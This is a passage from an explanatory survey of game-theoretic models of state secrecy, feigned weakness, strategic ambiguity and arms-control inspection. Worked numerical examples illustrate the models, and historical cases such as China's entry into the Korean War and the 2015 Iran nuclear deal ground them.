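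The middle type doesn't fight because its settlement of 30 dollars already reflects its ability to surprise an informed opponent. Secrecy would raise its chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, which is not worth 8 dollars. Secrecy raises the strongest type's chance by 24 points and the weakest type's by 8.

The leader could prevent the war by offering 28 dollars. The weakest type would accept, and anyone who still fought would probably be strong, so the leader would know how to prepare. The strongest type could then no longer surprise the leader and would reveal itself. In the usual models, a leader that wants to be sure of peace must satisfy its strongest possible rival, but in this model it needs to satisfy only the weakest. With these numbers, the offer is worth making only if the weakest type is less than eight times as likely as the strongest. It is twelve times as likely, so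 the offer is not worth making.

Lindsey proved general versions of these results. War never happens if it costs each side enough, which is more than about 13 dollars in the example. If it costs very little, all three types may fight. War is most likely when surprise has a moderate value, because the leader pays for peace if surprise is worth a great deal, and the trailing state reveals itself if surprise is worth very little.

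### Wars that come from overestimating a rival

In the earlier models, a leader that overestimates its rival offers too much, which keeps the peace. In Lindsey's model, the leader may also prepare against an attack that its rival cannot carry out. In the example, the weakest type of rival has no good indirect attack, but its chance of winning rises from 20 to 28 percent because the leader sometimes prepares against one. A willingness to fight is therefore poor evidence of strength. This weakens the reasoning in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, where a player's willingness to bet is evidence to the other that its roll was good.

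Lindsey's historical case is the start of the Seven Years' War in Europe. In early 1756 Britain feared both a French invasion across the Channel and an attack on British-held Minorca in the Mediterranean. France had given up on invading Britain by January and had no troop transports in its Channel ports, but it kept pretending that it would invade. Britain brought in 8,000 Hessian troops to defend the English coast and left the garrison on Minorca under strength. The French invaded and took Minorca, and Britain declared war as soon as news of the invasion reached London. Lindsey thinks Britain might well have avoided the war by sending a proper fleet. But the two countries were already fighting in North America, so the British mistake explains at most why the war spread to Europe when it did.

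His example of underestimation is the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, and Iraqi commanders thought they could inflict several thousand and then negotiate. But the planners expected only 3,000 to 5,000 casualties if they attacked through the desert west of the Iraqi army. The United States could easily have shown Iraq that satellite navigation made this possible, but Iraq would then have moved its forces, the best of which were in Kuwait.

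This was less clearly a secret. More than 80 percent of the navigation receivers American forces used were commercial models, and the political scientist John Mueller noted that Iraqi commanders could have learned about both the receivers and the terrain. On that reading, Iraq misjudged evidence it already had or could have found. The case still supports Lindsey's narrower claim that the United States had good military reasons not to correct the mistake. He uses both cases to illustrate the model, not to test it. He also cites a survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, nearly three-quarters of which involved surprise about the direction or place of the attack.

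### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The most important assumption is that a state cannot prove its strength without giving away its plan. But Buckner let Wilder learn how many guns he faced without revealing how Bragg would use them. If a trailing state can show, without revealing how, that it would win 64 percent of the time, the leader can make a suitable offer and has nothing new to prepare against. The strongest type then has no reason to fight. Sometimes, though, it is hard to show strength without helping the opponent prepare. American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan but rejected the idea, partly because Japan might then move prisoners of war near likely targets or concentrate its fighters against the bombers.

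The assumption that the two sides split the savings evenly after disclosure matters less. If anything, it makes peace easier, because a rival that instead faced a final offer would gain nothing by revealing its strength. Lindsey reports that other ways of dividing the savings lead to the same general results.

The model also rules out further bargaining once fighting begins. But a surprise attack reveals the secret it relied on, so both sides then know more about their chances and might settle. Lindsey answers that wars keep creating new opportunities for surprise, so a state may always have another plan to hide. That seems more plausible for a long war between large armies than for a single raid.

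### Uncertainty that states create themselves

In all of these models, one state starts with a secret. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, asked where such secrets come from. In their models, two states start with no private information and choose how much to spend on arms before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has bought, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that this incentive explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

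In a simplified version, only the trailing state can arm. It can secretly spend 5 dollars on weapons that raise its chance of winning from 35 to 50 percent. War costs each side 20 dollars, and the leader again makes a final offer. If the leader is sure that its rival has armed, it offers 30 dollars, but the rival would have done better to save the 5 dollars and still take the 30. If the leader is sure that its rival has not armed, it offers 15 dollars, but the rival would have done better to arm and fight for a net 25. So in equilibrium the leader cannot be sure either way. The trailing state arms 27 percent of the time, the leader makes the low offer one time in three, and war breaks out one time in eleven.

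Meirowitz and Sartori found that letting states reveal their arms perfectly leads to a peaceful equilibrium. The same happens in the example. A leader that can see its rival's weapons offers exactly what the rival would get from war, and the rival accepts. But the trailing state now always arms, because arming is worth 25 dollars after costs and staying unarmed is worth 15. It also got 25 on average under secrecy, and the leader keeps 70 in both cases. All the savings from avoiding war go into weapons, so neither side in this example would pay to make arms visible. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) raises a related worry about peace-brokering. If institutions make disputes less likely to end in war, states may fear disputes less and arm more.

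Proof brings peace in Meirowitz and Sartori's model but not always in Lindsey's. In Meirowitz and Sartori's, military advantage comes from arms, which help their owner whatever the opponent does, so a state loses nothing by showing them. In Lindsey's, it can come from a surprise plan, which helps only while the opponent prepares for something else. However, Lindsey notes that an opponent that sees new weapons may give way for now, buy more weapons of its own, and then demand a better deal. He classes this as a commitment problem.

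### Knowing one's own stakes better

Disclosure changes what a rival knows, but a state can also be unsure how much it stands to gain. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, September 2026) models what happens when it learns this. Two parties let a confrontation escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a level that neither can foresee. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, the party that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it.

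They prove that if both parties learn more about their own stakes, the confrontation is more likely to end before a disaster and both are better off on average. Suppose winning is worth an extra 0.5 on average. If each side knows little more than that average, their formula gives an 80 percent chance of a peaceful end. If the true stakes are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side knows its own exactly, the chance is 87 percent. It is higher because a side that discovers it has little to gain concedes early, and one concession ends the confrontation. Higher stakes make a peaceful end less likely. If winning is worth 1 to both sides instead of 0.5, the chance falls from 80 to 67 percent.

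In this model, what each party learns remains private and the parties cannot make offers, so the result is not about disclosure. It also depends on the parties being alike at the start. If only one of two similar parties learns a little more, peace still becomes more likely, but by half as much as if both had learned more. If the parties start out different, as a leading and a trailing state usually do, the same small gain in information can make a disaster more likely.

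## Formal models of concealment: why states understate their strength

Looking weak brings worse offers, so a state needs some other reason to understate its strength. It may fight better against an unprepared opponent, or it may need time to finish a weapon before a rival decides to stop it. A state with no weapon may also hide that fact and benefit from letting others suspect it has one.

### Asking for little and fighting by surprise

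By late September 1950, American-led United Nations forces had routed the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or continue north and unify Korea. China had threatened to intervene, but it had not sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River, mobilized its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. It had sent its warnings through state media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. American officials concluded that the risk was negligible.

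In late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, facing more than 440,000 UN troops. In fact there were over 300,000 Chinese troops. They had come by mountain roads and hidden by day. If aircraft appeared while a unit was marching in daylight, every man had to freeze, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to bring his troops home by Christmas, but a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

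Schelling found China's secret entry into the Korean War hard to explain. An early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN forces to halt well short of the Chinese border, while a secret one offered surprise but "no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, offers an explanation using a model in which the state with private information about its strength makes the demand, and its opponent can still arm after refusing.

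In the model, restated as a dispute over 100 dollars, the trailing state, which may be strong or weak, makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the leading state accepts, the dispute ends. If it refuses, it decides whether to spend 8 dollars on extra forces, and then war follows. The forces are worth buying against a strong rival, whose chance of winning they cut from 50 to 30 percent, but not against a weak one, whose chance they cut only from 10 to 5 percent. The leading state therefore arms only if it thinks the chance that its rival is strong is above 20 percent, and it can judge this only from the size of the demand.

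Suppose the leader initially thinks there is a one in three chance that its rival is strong. In what Slantchev calls a feint equilibrium, a weak rival always makes a modest demand. A strong rival makes the same demand half the time and a large one the other half. One modest demand in five then comes from a strong rival, which is just low enough that the leader does not arm in response. Only a strong rival makes a large demand, so the leader always arms if it refuses one. The sizes of the demands depend on the cost of war.

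| | War costs each side 20 dollars | War costs each side 5 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Modest demand | 38 | 23 |
| Chance that the leader refuses it | 0 | 25 percent |
| Strong type's war payoff against an unarmed leader | 30 | 45 |
| Large demand | 58 | 43 |
| Chance that the leader refuses it | 42 percent | 81 percent |
| Strong type's war payoff against an armed leader | 10 | 25 |

In both columns, the strong type does equally well on average with either demand, so it is willing to mix them. When war costs 20 dollars, the feint has little to do with surprise. The strong type simply takes a safe 38 dollars over a gamble on 58, and war breaks out only 7 percent of the time. When war costs 5 dollars, the strong type would rather fight an unprepared leader, which is worth 45 dollars to it, than have its modest demand of 23 accepted. It asks for little partly in the hope of a refusal. Slantchev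 calls this luring the opponent into war, and in this column war breaks out 34 percent of the time. (The 25 percent chance of refusal is one of many that would work. Below 9 percent the strong type would rather fight an armed leader, and above 44 percent the weak type would ask for a safe 15 dollars instead.)

A bigger payoff from surprise makes feints rarer. If the strong type's chance against an unarmed leader rose from 50 to 60 percent, the leader would have more to fear from being caught out and would arm at a 12 percent suspicion instead of 20. The strong type could then feign weakness only about a quarter of the time before the leader began to arm. Feints become more common if arming is expensive, and also if the leader starts out more confident that its rival is weak. (The manuscript contains a sentence that puts this last point the other way round, but its formula gives this result.)

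Slantchev also worked out a version in which each side chooses how much effort to put into the war. An opponent that thinks its rival is strong fights harder, so a strong state's payoff from war falls as its opponent becomes surer that it is strong. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2008) gives a numerical example from an earlier version with secrets on both sides. On the 100-dollar scale, the strong type asks for 45 dollars with 30 percent probability and 91 dollars otherwise. The opponent refuses the small demand 27 percent of the time and the large one 70 percent of the time. If the opponent refuses, war is worth 31 dollars to the strong type after the small demand and 20 dollars after the large one.

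The model fits several features of China's behaviour. At one point China said it would accept South Korean troops crossing the parallel as long as American troops did not, a smaller demand than keeping everyone out. Its armies were vulnerable to American air power, and MacArthur had assured President Truman that if they intervened there would be "the greatest slaughter". If China had revealed its armies, bombers might have destroyed them before they reached the front, and Washington might have sent more troops.

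But Slantchev concedes that the war may already have been unavoidable by November. When Mao decided to intervene, China may no longer have been able to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, China was only hiding its troops before a battle, as armies usually do, and the bargaining model adds little. Historians also disagree about the threats. Some think they were credible and that Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think China wanted to fight.

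### Would a strong state reveal itself if it could?

Lindsey objects that Slantchev's strong type hides only because it has no cheap way to prove its strength. If it could attach proof to its demand, it could get 58 dollars in the first column instead of the 38 it gets from the feint. The leader would accept that demand, because fighting a strong rival is worth only 42 dollars to the leader even when the leader arms. In the second column, proof would bring the strong type 43 dollars instead of an average of 28.50. If proof were free and credible, the strong type would always reveal itself and there would be no war.

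This seriously limits the argument, but much of it still holds. Proof often carries a penalty of its own. In the first column, the strong type would still prefer the feint if showing its forces lowered its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points beyond what the leader's arming already takes away. China's armies under American bombers were plausibly in that position. Proof may also be impossible, as it usually is for resolve. In Lindsey's model, where the secret is a plan of attack, some states conceal and fight even when proof carries no penalty of its own.

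Slantchev's warning about inference also still holds. In most signalling models, a state that could have mobilized openly but did not is probably weak. If strong states sometimes feign weakness, opponents can no longer safely assume this, and their confidence may result from deliberate deception. The deceiver, in turn, cannot treat an opponent's boldness as evidence that the opponent is strong when the deception caused that boldness.

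He drew a further conclusion about democracies, whose open politics make it harder for leaders to hide their resolve. If neither type can pass for the other, the weak type gets 30 dollars in the first column instead of 38. He also argues that the resolved type has to run a higher risk of war for the same terms. This second claim looks less secure because, without feints, the example allows equilibria in which the leader refuses the large demand anywhere from 38 to 58 percent of the time, a range that includes the feint equilibrium's 42 percent.

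### Hiding growth until it is complete

A state may also want to hide strength it does not have yet, to avoid preventive action, which is force or other coercive pressure used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the standard commitment problem, the rival grows stronger whatever anyone does, much as an economy grows. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. The threat of preventive war deters investments that other states can see, but a state that can hide its investment may try to finish before they find out. Knowing this, its adversaries may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

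In a simplified example, the trailing state receives 20 of the 100 dollars and the leader 80. The trailing state can spend 20 dollars to build a weapon that would raise its share to 50. If the leader launched a preventive strike, it would end up with 65 dollars, and the trailing state would have 5, minus whatever the trailing state had spent on the weapon.

If the leader can see the weapon under construction, it will strike, because 65 dollars is better than 50. The trailing state therefore builds nothing, and there is no war. If the leader can see nothing, this outcome is no longer stable. If the leader never struck, the trailing state would build, since the weapon would bring it a net 30 dollars instead of 20. But if the trailing state always built, the leader would always strike, and building would be pointless. In equilibrium, the trailing state builds half the time and the leader strikes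 one time in three. Half of those strikes hit a state that was building nothing.

Secrecy leaves both sides worse off here, with the trailing state averaging 15 dollars instead of 20 and the leader 65 instead of 80. The trailing state would do better if it could commit to staying open, but it can't, because once the leader trusts it, it gets 10 dollars more by hiding a project than by being honest.

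Reducing the leader's losses from preventive war does not reduce these mistakes. If a strike left the leader with 71 dollars instead of 65, the trailing state would build only 30 percent of the time, but the leader would still strike one time in three, so 70 percent of its strikes would hit a state with no project. Better intelligence does reduce these mistakes, even if it is far from perfect. If the leader had more than a 22 percent chance of discovering a project, and struck only when it found one, building would not be worth the risk for the trailing state.

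This motive for secrecy ends when the weapon is finished, at least if the weapon makes a strike too dangerous. The state then has to reveal it, because the leader won't improve its offer in response to a weapon it knows nothing about. A state with this motive therefore understates its progress at first and later announces its strength.

The motive is also weaker when states may have compatible goals. The example above depends on mutual suspicion, since every dollar the trailing state gains comes from the leader. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. Limited containment short of war gives the rising state less reason to fake cooperation, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In that model, rational preventive war occurs only when the declining state knows that their goals are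 incompatible.

### Leaving others in doubt

A state that has failed to build a weapon, or never tried, can still gain if others think it might have one. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that secretly decides whether to try to build an advanced weapon, an attempt that may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, and a big power decides whether to attack.

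The big power may be a dove that does not attack, a hawk that attacks whether or not the small state is armed, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if the small state is unarmed. The small state is probably normal, but there is a small chance that it is a dangerous type that might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists. Only the small state knows its type, and no inspector can check it.

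Without this second secret, unravelling would force every armed state to admit inspectors, and refusal would reveal weakness. The model still has an equilibrium like this, in which every state tries to arm because exposure as unarmed would invite attack from opportunists as well as hawks. In another equilibrium, nobody admits inspectors. An unarmed state stays silent so that opportunists can't tell whether it is armed. An armed state stays silent because the big power would infer from disclosure that it is the dangerous type, which benefits more from having weapons in peacetime, and even an opportunist would attack that type to remove the threat.

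A simplified example compares the two. An attack costs an unarmed small state 50 dollars and an armed one 10. Trying to build the weapon costs 8 dollars and succeeds half the time. One small state in ten is dangerous and always tries to build it. The big power has a 20 percent chance of being a hawk, a 40 percent chance of being an opportunist, and a 40 percent chance of being a dove. An opportunist gains 4 dollars by attacking an unarmed state and loses 36 by attacking an armed one. Leaving an armed state alone costs the opportunist 10 dollars if that state is normal and 60 if it is dangerous.

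| | All armed states admit inspectors | No state admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal small state tries to arm | 100 percent | 37 percent |
| Chance that the small state ends up armed | 50 percent | 22 percent |
| Chance of an attack | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Normal small state's average loss | 24 | 20 |
| Opportunist's average loss | 5.50 | 4.70 |

Without inspections, opportunists attack half the time, and the overall chance of an attack is the same as with them. But the small state arms much less often, because doubt about whether it is armed gives it part of the protection that a weapon would, and both sides do better. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that a big power can gain by not insisting on inspections. It cannot promise to spare a state that inspectors find unarmed, but an opportunist that doesn't know whether the state is armed will sometimes hold back.

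Doves and hawks always prefer ambiguity in the model, because inspections would not change what they do and would lead more states to arm. Opportunists would act on the information, so they may prefer inspections. In the example, they would prefer inspections if attacking an unarmed state gained them 6 dollars instead of 4, because normal states would then try to arm about half the time even under ambiguity. Baliga and Sjöström found that, in some cases, opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves send the same conciliatory message. A tough message always raises the risk that the small state will arm. Ambiguity can also hurt the small state, because some opportunists will attack it by mistake when it is armed.

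These results depend on how much the big power fears a dangerous owner. If it would rather leave even a dangerous armed state alone than attack it, disclosure always makes an attack less likely, so every armed state discloses instead of staying ambiguous. The model also leaves out prestige, which a state can gain only by showing its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström offer Israel as a possible example of an armed state that deters others without openly declaring its weapons, since a declaration might bring sanctions or a regional arms race. They also cite a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons.

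### Revealing some secrets and keeping others

Governments with many secret weapons repeatedly have to decide whether to reveal them. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, military assets that work only while they stay secret. Most earlier scholars thought that states have little reason to reveal them. Green and Long think this is truer in a crisis than in a long peacetime competition, where a state also wants to impress rivals and allies. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Either condition reduces the harm from exposure, because the state can replace what it loses or may lose nothing.

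Their case is American antisubmarine warfare in the Cold War. According to Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, Soviet missile submarines at first had to come fairly close to American shores because their missiles had a short range. As missiles improved and Western navies became better at finding submarines, the Soviet boats stayed in protected waters near home.

Holmes objects that a state need not choose between full secrecy and full disclosure. It could show that it can hit a ship from a certain distance and still hide how the missile and its sensors work. He adds that a weapon so secret that its crews never practise with it may fail when they need it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also argues for choosing what to reveal and when, with examples including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. Partial disclosure would weaken Slantchev's and Lindsey's reasons for concealment only if the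 adversary cannot work out a countermeasure just from knowing that the capability exists.

### When a state exaggerates, understates or says nothing

A state has most reason to exaggerate its strength when its opponent cannot check the claim and can respond only by offering more. Holmes, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, describes Soviet warships that carried their missiles, guns and antennae visibly on deck. American ships had far better technology, but they kept their missiles inside the hull and looked less impressive. Exaggeration becomes risky once the opponent can also arm or strike, because a false claim of strength can provoke the same response as a true one.

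A state has reason to understate its strength mainly when it has a real advantage to hide and its opponent could still act to counter it. In Slantchev's model, the opponent's preparations must be effective but too expensive to make on a faint suspicion. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the weapon must be unfinished and the chance of discovery low.

A state benefits from staying silent about its strength if revealing either weakness or strength would harm it. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack first if it is becoming strong. No single announcement can satisfy both, which was roughly Iraq's position after 1991. In the model, whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how accurate their intelligence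 is. Silence protects weak states only if some silent states have another reason for it, such as Baliga and Sjöström's armed states that fear looking dangerous. Otherwise strong states would disclose their strength and rivals would infer that the silent ones are weak, a process called unravelling.

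## Formal models of inspection: what the inspector learns besides compliance

The inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström's model learn only whether the small state has a weapon. Inspectors who search a real military base also see how its guards work, what condition its aircraft are in and where a missile would do the most damage, so a state with nothing forbidden to hide may still want to keep them out.

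Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a bargaining model of this problem. Their puzzle, much like Fearon's, is that rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms, yet they rarely do. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because a state can remove the fear by letting its rival inspect its factories and bases, which are open to inspection in a way that a leader's resolve is not. They wanted to know why states refuse such inspections.

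### Who moves, and what the monitor can see

In the model, a leading state and a trailing state share a stream of benefits over many short periods. In each period the leader either offers a division or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as an invasion, limited strikes, a covert attempt to overthrow the trailing state's government, sanctions or an arms build-up. "Conflict" here means any of these actions, which the model treats alike because each is costly and preserves the leader's advantage.

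If the leader makes an offer, the trailing state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and then whether to accept. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the state accepts, it can secretly pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt fails, the state can try again in the next period. A successful attempt becomes public at once because a newly armed state wants better terms.

At the start of the next period, the leader may receive a signal that the trailing state tried to arm. If that state is closed, the leader relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. An open state also allows inspections or overflights, or provides reports, which raise the chance of detection. The leader can miss an attempt but never receives a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would not change their results, but frequent ones would make deals harder, because the leader would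 sometimes punish a state that had complied.

What each side expects from conflict depends on the trailing state's condition.

| Trailing state's condition | Leader's value of conflict | Trailing state's value of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Open to monitoring, no new arms | Highest | Lowest |
| Closed to monitoring, no new arms | Middle | Middle |
| Newly armed | Lowest | Highest |

Coe and Vaynman call the difference between the first two rows the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal information that helps the monitor in a conflict. Inspection teams may include spies who recruit sources or choose targets. Overflights can show how good the state's other forces are, and even a voluntary report may let the leader infer something the state left out. If inspectors learn nothing that would help in a conflict, the first two rows are the same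 and there is no trade-off.

### What happens without a deal

If new arms are worth their cost, a trailing state without a deal stays closed and tries to arm in every period. The leader either tolerates this or starts a conflict. In the model both sides know about these attempts, so staying closed does not hide them. Coe and Vaynman point out that the state stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a conflict, which would lead the leader to offer it less or attack. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a secret weapons programme, although senior American officials treated Iraq's refusals as such evidence before 2003.

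Suppose the two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period and value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. If the trailing state succeeds, it can expect 5 from then on, half the total. Without new arms or a deal, it can expect 2.5. Conflict with a closed rival is worth 6 to the leader.

If the leader tolerates the attempts, they will use up about 0.53 on average before one succeeds, leaving 9.47 to share. The trailing state gets 2.5 of that and the leader gets 6.97. Since 6.97 is more than 6, the leader tolerates the arming. A deal that stopped the attempts would save the 0.53 for the two sides to share.

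### Closed deals and the transparency requirement

In a closed deal, the trailing state promises not to arm but admits no inspectors. The leader offers it better terms, and withdraws them if it catches the state cheating or discovers that it has armed. The deal holds if the trailing state expects to lose at least as much from punishment as it would gain from a secret attempt to arm.

In the example, an attempt gives the trailing state a 10 percent chance of moving from 2.5 to 5 in the next period, which is worth 0.225 today, or 0.125 after subtracting the cost. As a reward for compliance, the leader will offer at most the 0.53 that the deal saves, because beyond that it would do better with no deal. The trailing state loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and the leader notices. With these numbers, the leader has to notice at least 18 percent of failed attempts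 for the threat of losing the reward to deter an attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The required detection rate rises steeply with the speed of arming. If each attempt succeeded one time in five, the leader would need to catch 86 percent of attempts. The rate falls if new arms matter less, and 8 percent would be enough if they raised the trailing state's prospects to 4.5 instead of 5. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal capping a state at a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a deal banning them, because cheating on the cap shifts the balance of power less. They also expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and hard to mistake for civilian ships.

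### Open deals and the security requirement

If the leader's own intelligence misses too much, the trailing state can open itself to monitoring. An open deal must deter secret cheating just as a closed one must, but inspectors make cheating easier to detect. If openness has made conflict attractive to the leader, the leader may respond to cheating by attacking instead of just withdrawing the reward.

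Openness also gives each side a new way to break the deal. The leader can start a conflict using what its inspectors learned. The trailing state can expel the inspectors and arm openly, accepting that the leader will respond at once. An open deal therefore has to give each side at least as much as it could get by leaving, which is possible only if the total to be divided covers both amounts.

In the example, a trailing state that expels the inspectors loses 0.1 by making an attempt. In the next period it has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 5 and a nine-in-ten chance of receiving 2.5, an average of 2.75. Discounted by 0.9 and reduced by the 0.1, this is worth about 2.38 today. If conflict with an open rival is worth W to the leader, the option to start one in the next period is worth 0.9W today. The two sides have already divided this period's benefits, worth 1. The deal is possible only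 if 1 + 0.9W + 2.38 is no more than 10, so W can be at most about 7.4. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit the security requirement. If openness raises W above it, no division of the benefits will keep both sides in the deal.

The two requirements are hard to meet together, because the visits that catch more cheating usually also reveal more of everything else. Suppose inspections could take the forms below. The figures are illustrative, and the last two columns give the leader's value of conflict.

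| Inspections | Chance of detecting an attempt | Few other secrets at the sites | Many other secrets at the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 percent | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 10 percent | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Visits at short notice | 25 percent | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Any site at any time | 60 percent | 6.6 | 8.5 |

Only the visits in the last two rows meet the transparency requirement of 18 percent. If the sites hold few other secrets, these visits are also safe for the trailing state, and a deal is possible. If they hold many, either kind of visit gives the leader more than 7.4 from conflict, so the leader would break the deal. Scheduled visits would be safe but would miss too much. When the sites hold many secrets, then, the two sides cannot reach an agreement even though both would gain from one. Negotiating over how open to be doesn't help, because no level of openness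 is both safe and revealing enough.

When a deal is possible, the leader still has a reason to ask for more access than it needs. With visits at short notice, the leader must give the trailing state about 2.93 to keep it honest, but 2.72 is enough if inspectors can go anywhere at any time. A trailing state that resists this wider access may simply be protecting its share.

### When inspectors learn nothing else

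Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that if opening up does not change either side's prospects in a conflict, some deal is always possible, however much the trailing state would gain by arming. This holds even if the trailing state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the leader could respond only slowly.

Suppose the monitoring is perfect. If the trailing state cheats by arming quickly, the leader knows at once and takes as long to respond as it would have without a deal. So the deal leaves neither side militarily worse off than it would be without one, and it saves the cost of the arms and the response. In practice the monitoring does not have to be perfect, because the trailing state also gains from the deal and has something to lose by cheating.

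The word "always" depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that a state can achieve little before the leader notices and reacts. If each attempt in the example succeeded 30 percent of the time, no deal would hold, even if the leader detected every attempt by the next period. The state could accept one period's reward, make an attempt, and have a 30 percent chance of being armed before the leader could do anything. The result therefore doesn't cover a capability that a state could finish within one period.

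In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, a leading state may attack because it cannot see whether its rival is arming. Coe and Vaynman argue that this ignorance comes from a commitment problem. In their model, the rival could let the leading state look, but refuses because the leading state can't bind itself not to exploit what it sees.

The model assumes that the leader knows how much its inspectors' findings would help it and how much the trailing state fears them, but leaders often don't know this. The United States was largely unaware of how much Iraq's government feared that inspections would help its domestic enemies. A leader that underestimates such fears will read resistance as guilt, a mistake the model leaves out.

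### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

Inspectors need more access to reach the same confidence when a capability is small, quick to make, possible to produce at many sites, or hard to tell from civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few, and slow. Building the weapon takes little space, can happen at any of many military bases, and looks much like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors enforcing the second ban would have to go almost everywhere.

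What inspectors learn besides compliance also depends on the state that receives them. In a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, inspectors learn little that newspapers have not already reported. In a closed political system, the same visits may reveal corruption, a weak economy or dissent in the army. The risk of exposing other secrets is greatest where one organization runs both the forbidden activity and the government's own protection, because inspectors cannot examine one without the other.

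Coe and Vaynman use this reasoning to defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which critics faulted for leaving gaps. The deal provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for a weapon. Access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets. Iran might never have signed a deal without gaps, and imperfect monitoring may be sufficient if it catches cheating often enough.

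Coe and Vaynman also extended their model to let both states arm and inspect each other. The results are similar, but a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a mutual deal. With dual-use technology, states might avoid the trade-off by banning the civilian version too. For example, if nobody may build motor vehicles, any tank factory is a violation that spies can find without inspectors, but the states would also have to give up cars.

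They found that the trade-off blocked some agreements in all three of the cases they studied, which were Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Changing the trade-off

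States can sometimes ease the problem. In the example, a leader whose satellites raised its detection rate from 5 to 18 percent could make a deal without inspectors. The satellites would gather targets too, but they would do so with or without a deal, so they would give the trailing state no reason to refuse one. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union do without inspections in some agreements from the 1970s. They add that the trade-off depends partly on each side's beliefs about what it must keep secret, which can change. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership decided it needed less secrecy than it had thought. Joint experiments also led both governments to revise their views of how well instruments could monitor nuclear tests.

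New technology can also make the trade-off worse. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* outlines a paper in which Vaynman applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, tiny satellites, autonomous vehicles and 3D printing, examining where such tools would increase transparency but also the threat to the states that allow them in. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a tool helps if it detects violations without raising the leader's value of conflict by much. A sensor that can identify only a banned missile meets this condition, unlike a drone that films the whole base on its way to the missile.

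How much monitoring a state demands also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cheat. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of interstate wars. Some rely on each side's own reports, while others allow intrusive inspections. She argues that both kinds become more likely when a state grows less sure of its rival's incentives, especially after political upheaval there, such as a change of leader or public unrest.

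Suppose, for example, that mutual restraint without a formal agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies and −30 if the rival cheats. An agreement with self-reporting changes these payoffs to 9 and −16, because the reports are a small burden but give some warning of cheating. Inspections change them to 5 and −3. Having no restraint is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Self-reporting | Inspections | Best choice |
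|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8 | 7.75 | 4.6 | Informal restraint |
| 20 percent | 2 | 4 | 3.4 | Self-reporting |
| 60 percent | −14 | −6 | 0.2 | Inspections |
| 90 percent | −26 | −13.5 | −2.2 | No restraint |

A state that trusted its rival and now has doubts moves from the first row to the second. Vaynman calls this move hedging. A state that was almost sure its rival would cheat, and now sees some chance that it won't, moves from the last row to the third. She calls this move risking. In both cases greater uncertainty produces a formal agreement where there was none.

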